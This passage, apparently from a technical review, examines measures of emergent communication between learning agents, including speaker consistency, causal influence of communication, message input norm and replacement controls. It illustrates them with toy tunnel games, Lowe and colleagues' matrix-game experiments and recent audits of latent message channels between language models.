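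Eccles and colleagues noticed a related problem. If the listener is fixed, the speaker policy that maximizes positive listening does not depend on what the speaker sees, so a speaker rewarded with CIC could earn the reward without reporting anything it sees.

Listener weighting solves the problem in the tunnel game but not in every game. In the payoff game where IC was 0, both agents see all the payoffs. If the payoffs fully determine the speaker's action, they also determine its truthful message, so the listener could in principle work the message out. CIC is then 0 with either weighting, although swapping the message would reverse the listener's choice in half of the rounds. If the speaker instead chooses its action by coin toss, CIC is 1 bit in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 0.5 bits. In this example, therefore, CIC detects the listening that IC misses only if the payoffs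 leave the speaker's action uncertain.

It isn't clear which weighting Jaques and colleagues used in their experiments. Their main equations condition on the listener's view and memory. Their supplement conditions on "all relevant" background variables, and if these include the speaker's view, the result is speaker weighting. Speaker weighting would also be easier to compute, because the speaker's network already outputs its message probabilities. Calculating the probabilities the listener should expect would require averaging over everything the listener can't see, and the paper describes no model that does this. Jaques and colleagues tested other measures of the distance between the two distributions and found that the influence reward worked about equally well with each, but they report no such test for the weights.

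The code of Lowe and colleagues may not have followed their printed algorithm either. They give the lowest possible CIC as 1.386 with four messages, 1.792 with six and 2.303 with ten. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, but the lowest value the algorithm can produce is 0. The difference would arise if the code gave every message an equal weight and then left that weight out of the numerator inside the logarithm. With speaker weighting, the same error would have added the entropy of the speaker's messages, which was lower than these logarithms. Equal weighting is therefore the most likely explanation, but three numbers are weak evidence and only the code could confirm it.

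An advantage of equal weighting is that the score depends only on the listener. In the tunnel game, the score is 1 bit in every row. But equal weighting also counts messages the speaker never sends. If the channel has ten symbols and the speaker uses only two, the other eight receive 80% of the weight, and the listener's reactions to them may result only from how its network was initialized.

### Causal influence over several steps

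A message can also take effect later. If the listener stores a symbol and uses it five steps later, the symbol's one-step CIC is 0. In principle, the experimenter could try every sequence of messages, but five symbols give 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten messages. For future work, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the speaker's policy and following the behavior of nearby agents for a limited time.

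Eccles and colleagues took a different approach and measured the effect of all past messages on one action. Let xₜ be the listener's history up to step t, which contains its observations, its actions and the messages it received. Let x′ₜ be the same history with the messages removed. Then

CIC(xₜ) = H(aₜ | x′ₜ) − H(aₜ | xₜ)

is the amount by which the messages reduce the uncertainty about the listener's next action. Eccles and colleagues equate this with the KL divergence between the listener's policy given the full history and its policy given the history without messages. The two agree on average but not case by case. For example, suppose the treasure is on the left in 90% of rounds and the speaker reports it perfectly to an obedient listener. When B arrives, the entropy falls by 0.469 bits, but the KL divergence is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, because going right was so unexpected. When A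 arrives, the entropy falls by the same 0.469 bits, and the divergence is 0.152. Weighted by how often each symbol occurs, the divergences also average 0.469.

The policy without messages isn't directly available, so the network has to learn it. Eccles and colleagues run the listener's network a second time on the real observations and actions, with zeros in place of the messages, and train this second output to predict the first. The best prediction is the listener's average policy over the messages it tends to receive in that position, so this method amounts to listener weighting. It gives 1 bit for the perfect tunnel reporter and the obedient listener. The training also teaches the network to respond to zeros in place of messages with its average behavior instead of arbitrarily.

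The history without messages still contains the listener's past actions, which can reveal what the messages were. Suppose the tunnels are five steps long, and the speaker repeats its symbol at every step. The measure is 1 bit at the first step. The listener's first move then shows which tunnel it is in, so its later moves are predictable without the messages. The measure falls to 0 for the remaining four steps, even if the listener is still following the symbol and would turn around if it changed. The average over the five steps is 0.2 bits.

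To train listeners, Eccles and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a simpler distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities, because it made training more stable. For the obedient listener this distance is |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1. They do not treat a high value as a sign of success because, they say, most ways of making actions depend on messages hurt performance, especially before the speaker has a good code. They use the training term only to get the listener to start using the channel.

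### The message input norm

A test of the listener's network instead of its behavior takes much less computation. The first layer of the network multiplies each input by a set of numbers, its weights. Lowe and colleagues compute the norm of the weights on the message inputs, the square root of the sum of their squares. If this message input norm is 0, the first layer multiplies every message by zero, so the messages can't affect the listener.

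A norm above 0 for the message weights does not prove that the listener uses the messages. One unit in the first layer could add the message signal and another subtract it, and the two could cancel in the next layer. In the payoff games, the norm for the messages was about as large as the norm for the payoffs, although the messages had very little effect on what the listeners did. The two norms are also hard to compare, because a message is encoded as a single 1 among zeros, while the payoffs vary over a wider range.

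Even the conclusive result, a norm of 0, is unlikely in practice. Networks usually start with random weights, and ordinary reward training does not specifically push the message weights to exactly 0, so a listener that has learned to ignore the channel will normally have a positive norm.

### Counting the messages that make a difference

Cope and Schoots set a stricter condition, positive listening with sensitivity s, which requires a response to differ from the responses to at least s other messages. In the tunnel game with synonyms, where A and C mean left and B and D mean right, the obedient listener's response to A differs from its responses to B and D, so its sensitivity is 2. A listener that responded differently to all four symbols would have a sensitivity of 3, the most that four symbols allow. Cope and Schoots let s go as high as the number of messages, but a response can't differ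 from itself, so the real limit is one lower. This affects their strictest category, "sensitively listening", which requires s to equal the smaller of the number of messages and the number of possible observations. As the definition is written, a listener with at least as many possible observations as messages can never qualify.

Sensitivity counts differences regardless of their size. A listener that goes left with probability 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 or 0.53 after the four symbols has the maximum sensitivity of 3, although the symbols barely affect its behavior. CIC depends on how large the differences are. With equal weights, this listener would score about 0.0004 bits, and the obedient listener with synonyms would score 1 bit.

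### Is causal influence necessary and sufficient?

Lowe and colleagues summarize their advice in a table showing which measures are sufficient and which are necessary for positive signaling or positive listening. A measure is sufficient if a positive result proves that the behavior is present, and necessary if the behavior can't occur without a positive result. In the table, "qualitative analysis" means inspecting which messages go with which situations.

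| Measure | Sufficient for signaling | Necessary for signaling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Context independence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Message entropy | No | No | No | No |
| Instantaneous coordination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Message input norm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reward gain from a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
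| Qualitative analysis | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Causal influence of communication | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Causal influence of communication (CIC) is the only measure the table marks as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. Lazaridou and Baroni repeat the claim in their survey, describing a high CIC as "both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and thus communication".

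CIC is sufficient for listening. For any choice of weights, if CIC is above 0 and the experimenter has held everything else fixed, at least two messages lead to different action probabilities. They can't both produce the same behavior as silence, so at least one of them meets the definition. The "yes" for IC in the same column is wrong, because the listener that glimpses the treasure has an IC of 1 bit without listening.

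A high CIC is weaker evidence of communication than of listening. When the tunnel speaker chooses its symbol by coin toss, CIC with the obedient listener is 1 bit under any of the weightings. But the symbol carries no information about the treasure, and the listener earns 0.5, which it could have earned alone. Lowe and colleagues are more cautious in their table, which lists CIC as insufficient for positive signaling.

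A listener can meet the definition of positive listening and still have a CIC of 0. With speaker weighting, this happens to the obedient listener whenever the speaker reports perfectly. With listener weighting, it happens when the speaker always sends A and the listener goes left after A but chooses at random in silence. A has a probability of 1, so there is no other message to compare it with. Equal weighting handles both of these cases but fails for a listener that goes left after any symbol and chooses at random in silence, because its responses to all symbols are identical.

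The claim can be corrected for immediate responses by giving every message a positive weight and counting silence as a message. One-step CIC is then above 0 in a given situation exactly when some message changes the probabilities of the listener's next action. It would still miss a listener that stores the symbol and acts on it only later. A "high" value would also still not be necessary. For example, a listener that goes left with probability 0.50 in silence and 0.51 after A meets the definition of positive listening, but its CIC is only about 0.00007 bits with equal weights on A and silence.

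## Experiments in which agents signal and no one listens

A tunnel speaker can report the treasure perfectly to a listener that ignores every symbol. Lowe and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained agents, whose messages matched their own actions while their partners acted almost as if they had received no messages. Training might be expected to prevent this, because a speaker gains nothing by informing a partner that ignores it. Lowe and colleagues traced the match between messages and actions to the way they had built the agents' networks.

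### Payoff games with a channel

The experiments use matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and a table gives each agent's reward for every pair of actions. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, each agent picks the opera or the fight. If both pick the opera, the first agent gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both pick the fight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they pick differently, both get 0.

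Lowe and colleagues added cheap talk before the actions. In each round, both agents saw both agents' payoffs. One agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other saw it and replied with a symbol, and then both acted. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively, so there were always enough symbols to name every action.

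Each agent was a small neural network with two layers, followed by separate outputs for its action, its message and a baseline, which was the reward it expected to get. The agents learned with REINFORCE, which makes the choices in a round more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. The same reward trained both the action and the message, but the message counted for a tenth as much in training. A small bonus for varied behavior kept the agents exploring. Each pair played 250,000 games, and most results are averages over ten pairs.

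### Fixed payoffs

In the first experiment, the payoffs stayed the same in every round. Speaker consistency (SC), the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, stayed close to 0:

| Game | Average reward | SC (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.001 | 0.000 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1.500 | 0.000 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Random payoffs, 2 actions | 1.286 | 0.000 |
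| Random payoffs, 4 actions | 2.896 | 0.001 |
| Random payoffs, 8 actions | 3.997 | 0.015 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on mutual defection, which pays 1 each, although cooperating would have earned them 3 each. In the Battle of the Sexes, they learned to meet without talking. The average reward of 1.5 is midway between the payoffs at the two meeting places. If the recorded reward is that of one agent, five runs ending at the opera and five at the fight would produce the error margin of ±0.316. In Matching Pennies, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the agents cycled between actions.

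Lowe and colleagues explain that a message is useful here mainly for reducing an agent's uncertainty about what its partner will do. If the payoffs never change, the partner soon falls into a habit, and adapting to that habit is easier than inventing a code.

### Random payoffs

To keep the agents uncertain, the researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round. This time the messages looked meaningful on all three signaling measures:

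| Measure | Messages | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC (nats) | Trained | 0.187 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| | Random | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Message entropy (nats) | Trained | 1.116 | 0.934 | 0.855 |
| | Random | 1.386 | 1.789 | 2.298 |
| Context independence | Trained | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.182 |
| | Random | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.021 |

An SC of 0.187 nats is 0.27 bits, about what a tunnel speaker transmits when it picks the matching symbol four times in five. SC in these games cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the trained speakers conveyed between a quarter and a third of the maximum. Lowe and colleagues plotted which symbols went with which actions for one pair of agents in the smallest games, and the plot showed that one of the two was clearly signaling its next action.

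A natural explanation for these results is that the agents learn to announce their moves whenever their interests overlap, because each needs to predict its partner's move to choose a good reply and the changing payoffs make that hard. Before 2019, many papers would have stopped at a sensible explanation like this one, after giving agents a channel and finding a statistical link between their messages and moves.

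### What the listeners did

Lowe and colleagues then measured the causal influence of communication (CIC), which compares a listener's action probabilities across the messages it might have received in the same game.

| Actions | Lowest possible CIC, as reported | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

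The score is lowest when changing the message has no effect on the listener, and that lowest value should be 0, not the logarithm of the number of symbols. The version Lowe and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same lowest values. As explained earlier, the most likely cause is a message weight missing from the calculation, which would add that logarithm to every score.

If so, subtracting the floors gives true averages of about 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats. The maximum for a listener with two actions is 0.693 nats, so the messages had about 3% of their greatest possible influence in the smallest games and practically none in the largest.

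The last column of the table can include listeners that visibly respond to the symbols, because the cutoff, 2% of 1.386, is 0.028 nats. A listener that plays its first action with probability 0.61 after two of the symbols and 0.39 after the other two would score 0.024 if the symbols are weighted equally, and would still be counted among the 89.3%. Because the cutoff is a percentage of the floor, it also rises with the number of symbols, to 0.046 in the largest games. Some of the increase from 89.3% to 99.9% may therefore come from the looser cutoff, though the averages fall as well.

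In the remaining tenth of the smallest games, the message made more of a difference. These agents do listen under the loose definition of positive listening, which requires only some response to some message. The experiment found strong signaling but very weak listening.

### Taking the communication apart

The researchers then trained new agents in three altered versions of the random-payoff games. In the first, they scrambled the channel by replacing each message with a random symbol before any agent saw it. In the second, they gave each agent separate networks for its actions and its messages. In the third, they set the weight of the message in training to zero, so the agents never learned from reward what to send.

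| Version | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Reward, 4 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| No message training | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |

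(These scores come from the last 10,000 games of training, which probably explains why the unaltered agents differ slightly from the test scores above.)

The agents earned about as much reward with a useless channel as with a working one. The largest gap between any two versions of the same game is 0.07, and the margins of error are between 0.07 and 0.15.

When messages were scrambled, no partner ever saw what an agent had sent, so the messages could not have earned any agent a reward. Speaker consistency (SC) was about the same anyway, so the high scores can't be explained by partners responding to the messages. Lowe and colleagues call the link between an agent's messages and its actions "a byproduct of optimization".

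SC also stayed high without the message training, and in the largest games it was higher than with training, though the difference was within the error margins. The bonus for varied messages has its own weight in the published objective, so it would still apply in this version. Because it pushes messages toward randomness, it could only have weakened the link between an agent's messages and its actions.

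Only using separate networks made a big difference. The paper states that SC "completely disappears" with them, which is right for the largest games, where SC was 0.020, close to the 0.016 with random messages. But with four actions, SC was still 0.124, about a quarter of the unaltered score and well above the 0.008 with random messages. Both networks receive the same payoffs, so their outputs can be correlated even if the networks have nothing else in common. That might explain the remaining SC, but not why it was so much larger in the middle-sized games than in the others.

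### How shared layers produce a signal

In the unaltered agents, the action output and the message output are both computed from the activations of the network's last shared layer. The action output can only use weighted sums of these activations, so to choose correctly, it needs the layer to place situations calling for action 1 on one side of a dividing line and those calling for action 2 on the other. Reward training produces this separation because the agent plays better with it.

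The message output is also a linear function of the same sorted numbers. Suppose the shared layer is a single number h, which is +2 when the payoffs favor action 1 and −2 when they favor action 2, and the two cases are equally common. If the message output's random initial weights are 0.5 for symbol A and −0.3 for symbol B, then in the first case A scores 1.0 and B scores −0.6. The network converts the difference, 1.6, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83 for A. In the second case, the signs flip and A has a probability of 0.17. An agent that always takes the favored action will therefore send A five times in six before action 1, and its SC is 0.35 bits, or 0.24 nats, even though its message output is untrained. The link would vanish only if the two random weights were equal.

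Lowe and colleagues looked for this sorting directly. They recorded the last layer's activations for 100 random games with two actions and plotted them in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which compresses many numbers into a few. The points separated according to the agent's action in shared networks, but not in the last layer of a separate message network.

The plots and the altered versions support the same explanation, and the version without message training supports it most directly. An agent that never learns what to say still sends messages that reveal its next move, because each message is a by-product of the computation that chooses the move.

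### Why the listeners didn't use the signal

The messages were linked to the sender's actions, whatever the cause, so a listener could have used them to predict what its partner would do. To find out why the messages didn't help, Lowe and colleagues trained probes, small networks that guess the partner's action. They trained some probes on an agent's inputs and others on the last layer of its network, in each case with and without the partner's message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy. They conclude that the messages repeated what the payoffs already revealed.

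Accuracy is a crude measure for this purpose, but the rules of the game make the conclusion likely. The listener sees everything that its partner's network sees, so a listener that had learned how that network behaves could predict the partner's action without the symbol. The symbol can add information only if the speaker's action depends on which symbol it happened to send, as when it picks an action at random, announces it and then takes it. The rules allow this, because each agent sees both messages before acting.

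Listeners in the two-tunnel game, by contrast, cannot see the treasure, so the symbol is not redundant with anything they already know. Matrix games in which both agents see everything are unusually likely to produce signaling without listening, so their results are limited evidence about games with private information.

Still, a redundant message can be worth having if it saves the listener a difficult calculation, and in the largest games there was plenty to gain. Suppose one agent works out which of its eight actions would pay it most once the partner gives its best reply, announces that action and keeps its word. Each agent then gets, on average, the best of eight random payoffs, which is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With the stated variance of 3, that comes to about 2.5, more than twice the 1.12 the agents earned. (The true figure may be higher. If the payoffs had a variance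 of 3 and the two agents' payoffs were independent, even perfect cooperation in the smallest games would average only 1.26 per agent, less than the 1.43 the trained agents earned. A standard deviation of 3 would fit the rewards better.)

The agents could act against their own messages, so a listener would have reason to be careful. But the calculation shows that the channel could have been useful. The agents failed to learn a use for it, and a positive SC did not reveal that failure.

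### Repeated games

In most games worth studying, the agents meet more than once, so Lowe and colleagues ran a version in which each agent remembered the actions and messages of the previous five rounds and valued future rewards as well as the current one. They replaced REINFORCE with A2C, which here judged each choice by the rewards of the next five rounds.

| Version | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
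|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.169 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Separate networks | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 |

SC was lower than before in the larger games, but the pattern held, and this time separate networks removed nearly all of the SC in the medium-sized games too. The researchers report no CIC for repeated games, so the table shows that signaling can arise without a listener, but not whether the agents in the unaltered version paid attention to each other. They also observed similar behavior in the single-round games when both agents spoke at once and when only one spoke.

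### How often this happens

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this failure can occur wherever the action and message outputs share layers, an ordinary design in reinforcement learning, and so may occur occasionally. They don't claim that it is common. They wanted to show that a measure of signaling can't replace a measure of listening, and one clear case is enough to show that.

Later researchers have kept the distinction but have not always heeded the warning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs positive signaling with the mutual information between state and message, and positive listening with the causal effect of messages on actions. By that standard, the agents in the matrix games still signal, since their messages depend on the payoffs. But *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020), which cites the 2019 paper for its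 method, scored both speaking and listening by co-occurrence. It divided the mutual information between messages and actions by the average of their entropies, once for each agent as speaker and once as listener, and called the results speaking and listening consistency. A listener that saw the treasure and ignored the symbol would still get a perfect listening score.

None of the more recent experiments below repeats the matrix games, but some examine signaling and listening separately. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) measured how well the agents' messages reflected the state of the environment, and compared agents that exchanged messages with agents that relied only on messages they had inferred themselves. Exchanging messages helped most when the agents perceived the world differently, which is when a message is least likely to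 be redundant. The agents learned by imitating expert actions rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result provides little evidence about how often reward training leaves a channel unused.

Agents can also respond to each other's signals without agreeing on what they mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender and receiver of a Lewis game are in separate environments and share very few observations. The paper measures how well they coordinate separately from how far they interpret the signals in the same way. Its subtitle describes the agents as "learning to coordinate without being understood".

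The clearest contrast with the matrix games comes from a predator–prey game in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three agents search a 10 × 10 grid, and one of them is blind by design. In the example shown, another agent finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts a message, and at step 10 the blind agent reverses direction and heads for the prey. Because it can't see, it has no other obvious way to learn where to go. But this is one recorded game without an intervention, so the turn could be a coincidence. To measure signaling, the paper uses the name "speaker consistency" for yet another quantity, the similarity between messages sent on the same type of event. A speaker that always sent the same message would get the highest possible score.

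## Whether the listener responds to the channel or to the message's content

To find out whether the broadcast made the blind predator turn, an experimenter could replay that game and change the message at step 9. The result would depend on whether the replacement was an empty channel, a random message or a real message from another game. The listener may respond to a message arriving (a presence effect), to which message it was (an identity effect), or to what the message conveys about the current situation (a content effect).

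A small change to the two-tunnel game separates these effects. Suppose the listener can also wait outside for a reward of 0, and that it always does so when it receives no symbol.

| Speaker and listener | Reward in silence | Reward with another round's symbol | Reward with this round's symbol | Does swapping A for B change the listener's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker reports the treasure; listener enters a random tunnel after any symbol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
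| Speaker tosses a coin; listener obeys the symbol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Speaker reports the treasure; listener obeys the symbol | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

All three listeners meet Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening because they act differently after a message than after silence. Causal influence measures whether different messages lead to different actions. With equal weight on A and B, it is 0 for the listener that enters at random and 1 bit for the two listeners that obey the message. Neither test distinguishes the coin-tossing speaker from the honest one. To do that, the experimenter has to compare the reward when the listener receives this round's symbol with the reward when it receives a symbol from another round.

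### Why silence is a poor replacement

Emptying the channel can change the behavior of a listener that never met an empty channel in training, even if it got no information from the symbols. Suppose the listener adds a constant to the weight of the symbol it received and enters with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the total. With a constant of −1 and a weight of 3 for both A and B, the total is 2 after either symbol, and the listener enters 88% of the time. A listener with a constant of 2 and weights of 0 would behave identically throughout training, because every round brings exactly one symbol, so the reward can't favor either version. When the experimenter empties the channel, the second listener still enters 88% of the time, but the first one's total drops to −1 and it enters only 27% of the time. If the first listener picks its tunnel at random, its average reward falls from 0.44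 to 0.13.

Comparing a message with silence is a fair test only if the listener encountered silence in training, as happens when speakers can choose to say nothing. Otherwise the experimenter needs a different comparison.

Training a second set of agents without a channel avoids giving the listener unfamiliar input. But it compares two different sets of agents, so it measures how much the channel helped over the whole of training, not whether a particular listener used a particular message.

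Replacing the message with a random symbol keeps the channel active, but the speaker may never send that symbol. Causal influence has the same weakness when it gives every message equal weight. A message the speaker sent in another case avoids this problem and lacks only a connection to the present case. It is usually the most sensible replacement when messages are long strings or vectors of real numbers, since most possible messages would be gibberish.

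The size of the content effect depends on which round the experimenter takes the replacement symbol from. In the tunnel game, a symbol from a random other round is correct half the time, so the average reward of a listener that always follows the symbol falls from 1 to 0.5. If the experimenter chooses a round in which the treasure was on the other side, the reward falls to 0, which doubles the measured effect.

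### Replacements in agents that learned by reinforcement

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, tried several replacements on agents that had learned their code through reinforcement learning with A2C, the algorithm Lowe and colleagues used for repeated games. They mainly studied whether agents come to monitor their own messages, but their design also shows how much a single message matters to the listener.

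Two agents play a ten-step game. Each has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the start. At every step, each agent takes two actions, and the correct choice depends on its own state for one and on its partner's state for the other. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent. Sending a symbol carries a small penalty, so this is not quite cheap talk. With messages, the agents got the partner-dependent action right 91% of the time, compared with a third of the time (chance level) without them.

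Each agent also hears back its own previous symbol, sometimes garbled. Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch at step 2, so that an agent heard back a different symbol from the one it had chosen, and let the agent respond at step 3. They then gave the listener either the agent's actual message, silence, or a symbol the same agent had sent at the same step of another game. They compared the listener's scores from step 4 onward between these conditions and subtracted the corresponding difference in games without a mismatch, to remove the general value of a message at that step.

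The listener was 7.5 points more accurate with the actual message than with silence (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.6), and 7.9 points more accurate than with the symbol from another game (2.9 to 12.9). Both gains were positive in all ten trained pairs. The two comparisons probably agree because silence is an ordinary message for these agents. The penalty for speaking may also contribute, since the symbol from another game may often have been silence.

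The benefit of the correct message depended heavily on timing. Compared with the symbol from another game, it added 25.0 points when the mismatch came at step 1 but only 1.1 points, with an interval that includes 0, when the mismatch came at step 3. By step 3, the listener's network had already stored its partner's state, so a correct message added little. A weak content effect can therefore mean that the listener already has the information in the message, as in the payoff games where both agents saw everything.

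In a variant with five pairs, the sender's state changed partway through the game, and the choice of replacement mattered much more. The sender's update gained 38.7 points over silence, 25.1 over a symbol from another game, and 13.7 over the symbol the sender would have sent before the change. The gain over silence was probably largest because silence left the listener with an outdated belief, while a symbol from another game was sometimes right by luck. With the channel as noisy as in training, the interval for the smallest of these gains included 0.

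Wu and Xiao also paired agents from different training runs. When first received, a symbol from the listener's own partner raised the probability the listener gave to the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 pairings of agents from different runs, the average gain was 0.001, and communication made performance worse in 51 of them. The speakers' symbols still depended on the state, but the listeners had learned different codes. A content effect therefore requires a shared code as well as an informative message.

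### A causal audit of latent messages

The language-model agents in the following experiments did not learn their codes by reinforcement learning. Large language models are trained on text, so they can already write messages that other models can read. Developers have also begun to pass one model's internal numbers to another instead of text, which is called latent communication. People cannot read these messages, so it is especially hard to tell what the receiver does with them.

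Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, a paper that came out in July 2026 under the next year's date, audited a channel of this kind. They used two ready-made models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and an existing method in which the sender computes for 40 steps without writing words and hands its stored internal numbers to the receiver, which writes the answer. They kept the receiver and its prompt fixed and compared four settings:

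- no message
- the sender's message about the current problem
- the sender's message about another problem from the same test, of about the same length
- a message the receiver had produced itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation

From these, they derived five measures, three of which borrow their names from the earlier work on reinforcement learning.

| Measure | What it compares |
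|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message and a fact about the sender, mainly whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with another problem's |
| Content-attributable gain | The receiver's accuracy with the current message and with another problem's |
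| Self-substitution gap | The receiver's accuracy with the current message and with its own |

Here, positive listening measures a presence effect. Causal influence of communication measures an identity effect by comparing messages in pairs, rather than comparing each one with an average over all messages. Content-attributable gain measures the content effect.

The channel's overall effect on accuracy is the content effect plus the change in accuracy when the listener receives another problem's message instead of no message. The figures below are in percentage points. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems.

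| Test | Model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Another problem's message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

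On GSM8K, the overall effect for the smaller model is 3 answers in 300, so anyone who compared only performance with and without the channel would conclude that the channel had almost no effect. The two components of the overall effect are much larger, and both 95% intervals exclude 0. Both components have the opposite sign for the larger model.

On MATH-500, the channel helped a lot, but more than half of the smaller model's gain and about four fifths of the larger model's also appeared when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the smaller model's content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Its lower end is the smallest possible difference above 0, because 60 problems with four replacement messages each give steps of 1/240, or 0.42 points. The larger model's interval includes 0, as do the intervals on ARC-Challenge.

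Zhang and Emu's split is arithmetically exact, but the figure for another problem's message doesn't isolate the effect of a message's presence, because that message also has content, which is wrong for the current problem. The loss of 6.17 points on GSM8K might come from the disruption of receiving any latent message, or from the receiver taking in details of the wrong problem. An obedient tunnel listener given a symbol from the wrong round loses reward for the second reason.

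*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) used a control that gave the receiver a message from a different question and reordered the answer options. These changes carried no information about the right answer, but they created about as much room for improvement as real messages did, if one could always pick the better of the receiver's answers. The paper does not divide the gain from real messages into a part due to content and a remainder, because the real messages and the replacements changed the receiver's answers on different questions. The same could be true on GSM8K, where the problems the receiver got wrong because of another problem's message may not be the ones it got right because of the correct message.

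The size of the shift in the receiver's predictions also did not reliably predict performance. Zhang and Emu measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the first token of the receiver's answer. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed large shifts but no overall gain, while some on MATH-500 showed small shifts and a clear gain.

### Messages the receiver wrote itself

A message about the current problem can help even if the sender contributes nothing of its own, since the listener might have written an equally good message given the same extra computation. The self-substitution gap tests for this. The gap would be large in the tunnel game, because a listener that can't see the treasure can't write itself a useful message. It could easily be 0 if both agents can see the whole problem.

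On GSM8K, the smaller model's gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes 0. The sender's message did better than a message about another problem, but there was no sign that it did better than the receiver's own message. On MATH-500, the smaller model's gap was +6.67 points, and that interval also includes 0.

For the larger model on MATH-500, the gap between the sender's messages and the receiver's own was +10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. The sender's messages also gained exactly 10.00 points over no message, so the receiver's own messages gained nothing on average. The sender's messages about the wrong problems gained 8.13 points, so most of the sender's advantage came from something its messages had in common, whatever the problem. The gap amounts to only 4 net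 answers out of 40, from one run per problem. Zhang and Emu had set a margin of 1 point either way for calling an effect negligible, and none of the intervals they plotted for the content effect or the gap fits inside it, so the experiments can't show that any of these effects is absent.

### Shuffling the records instead of the messages

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether receivers listened, without replacing any messages during play. The players were language models with no further training, which could send each other only numbers, ten per message. For each combination of model, game and pair of assigned personalities (cooperative or selfish), the study calculated the mutual information between the most frequent number in each received message and the receiver's choice to cooperate or not. The recorded messages were then reassigned to other runs 300 times to check whether the real figure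 stood out from the shuffled ones. The real and shuffled figures have the same small-sample bias, so it cancels out.

In single-round games, the dependence was significant in 21 of 60 combinations when the agents were told to send a message, and in 23 of 57 when they were told only to output random numbers. When a computer supplied the random numbers, it was significant in 0 of 53. About 5% of combinations would be significant by chance alone.

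Buscemi and colleagues argue that in single-round games the received message must have influenced the receiver's choice, because nothing else the receiver saw varied between runs. That isn't quite right, because each agent also saw its own message. The agent that wrote second had read the first agent's numbers and sometimes continued them, so its message could match the first agent's choice without affecting that choice.

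As described, the test also pools the two agents of each pair, which matters when one is cooperative and the other selfish. In one of the games, the most common exchange was a cooperative agent sending 3s and cooperating while a selfish agent sent 5s and defected. Receiving 5s is then correlated with cooperating, and receiving 3s with defecting, even if neither agent reads the other's numbers. Mixed pairs account for 32 of the 96 possible combinations, so they could in principle explain all 21 significant results, unless the shuffling kept the two agents' messages apart. The clean result for the computer's random numbers doesn't rule this out, because those numbers have no connection with personality. A better test would give the receiver a message sent in another run by an agent with the same role and personality as the actual sender.

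### Errors that follow the message

A listener's mistakes after a wrong message can show whether it used the content. A listener merely confused by an unfamiliar input should make scattered mistakes, while one that uses the content should make the particular mistake the message points to. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) uses this distinction to define "substitution", in which the receiver would have answered correctly without the message but switches to the sender's specific wrong answer after receiving it.

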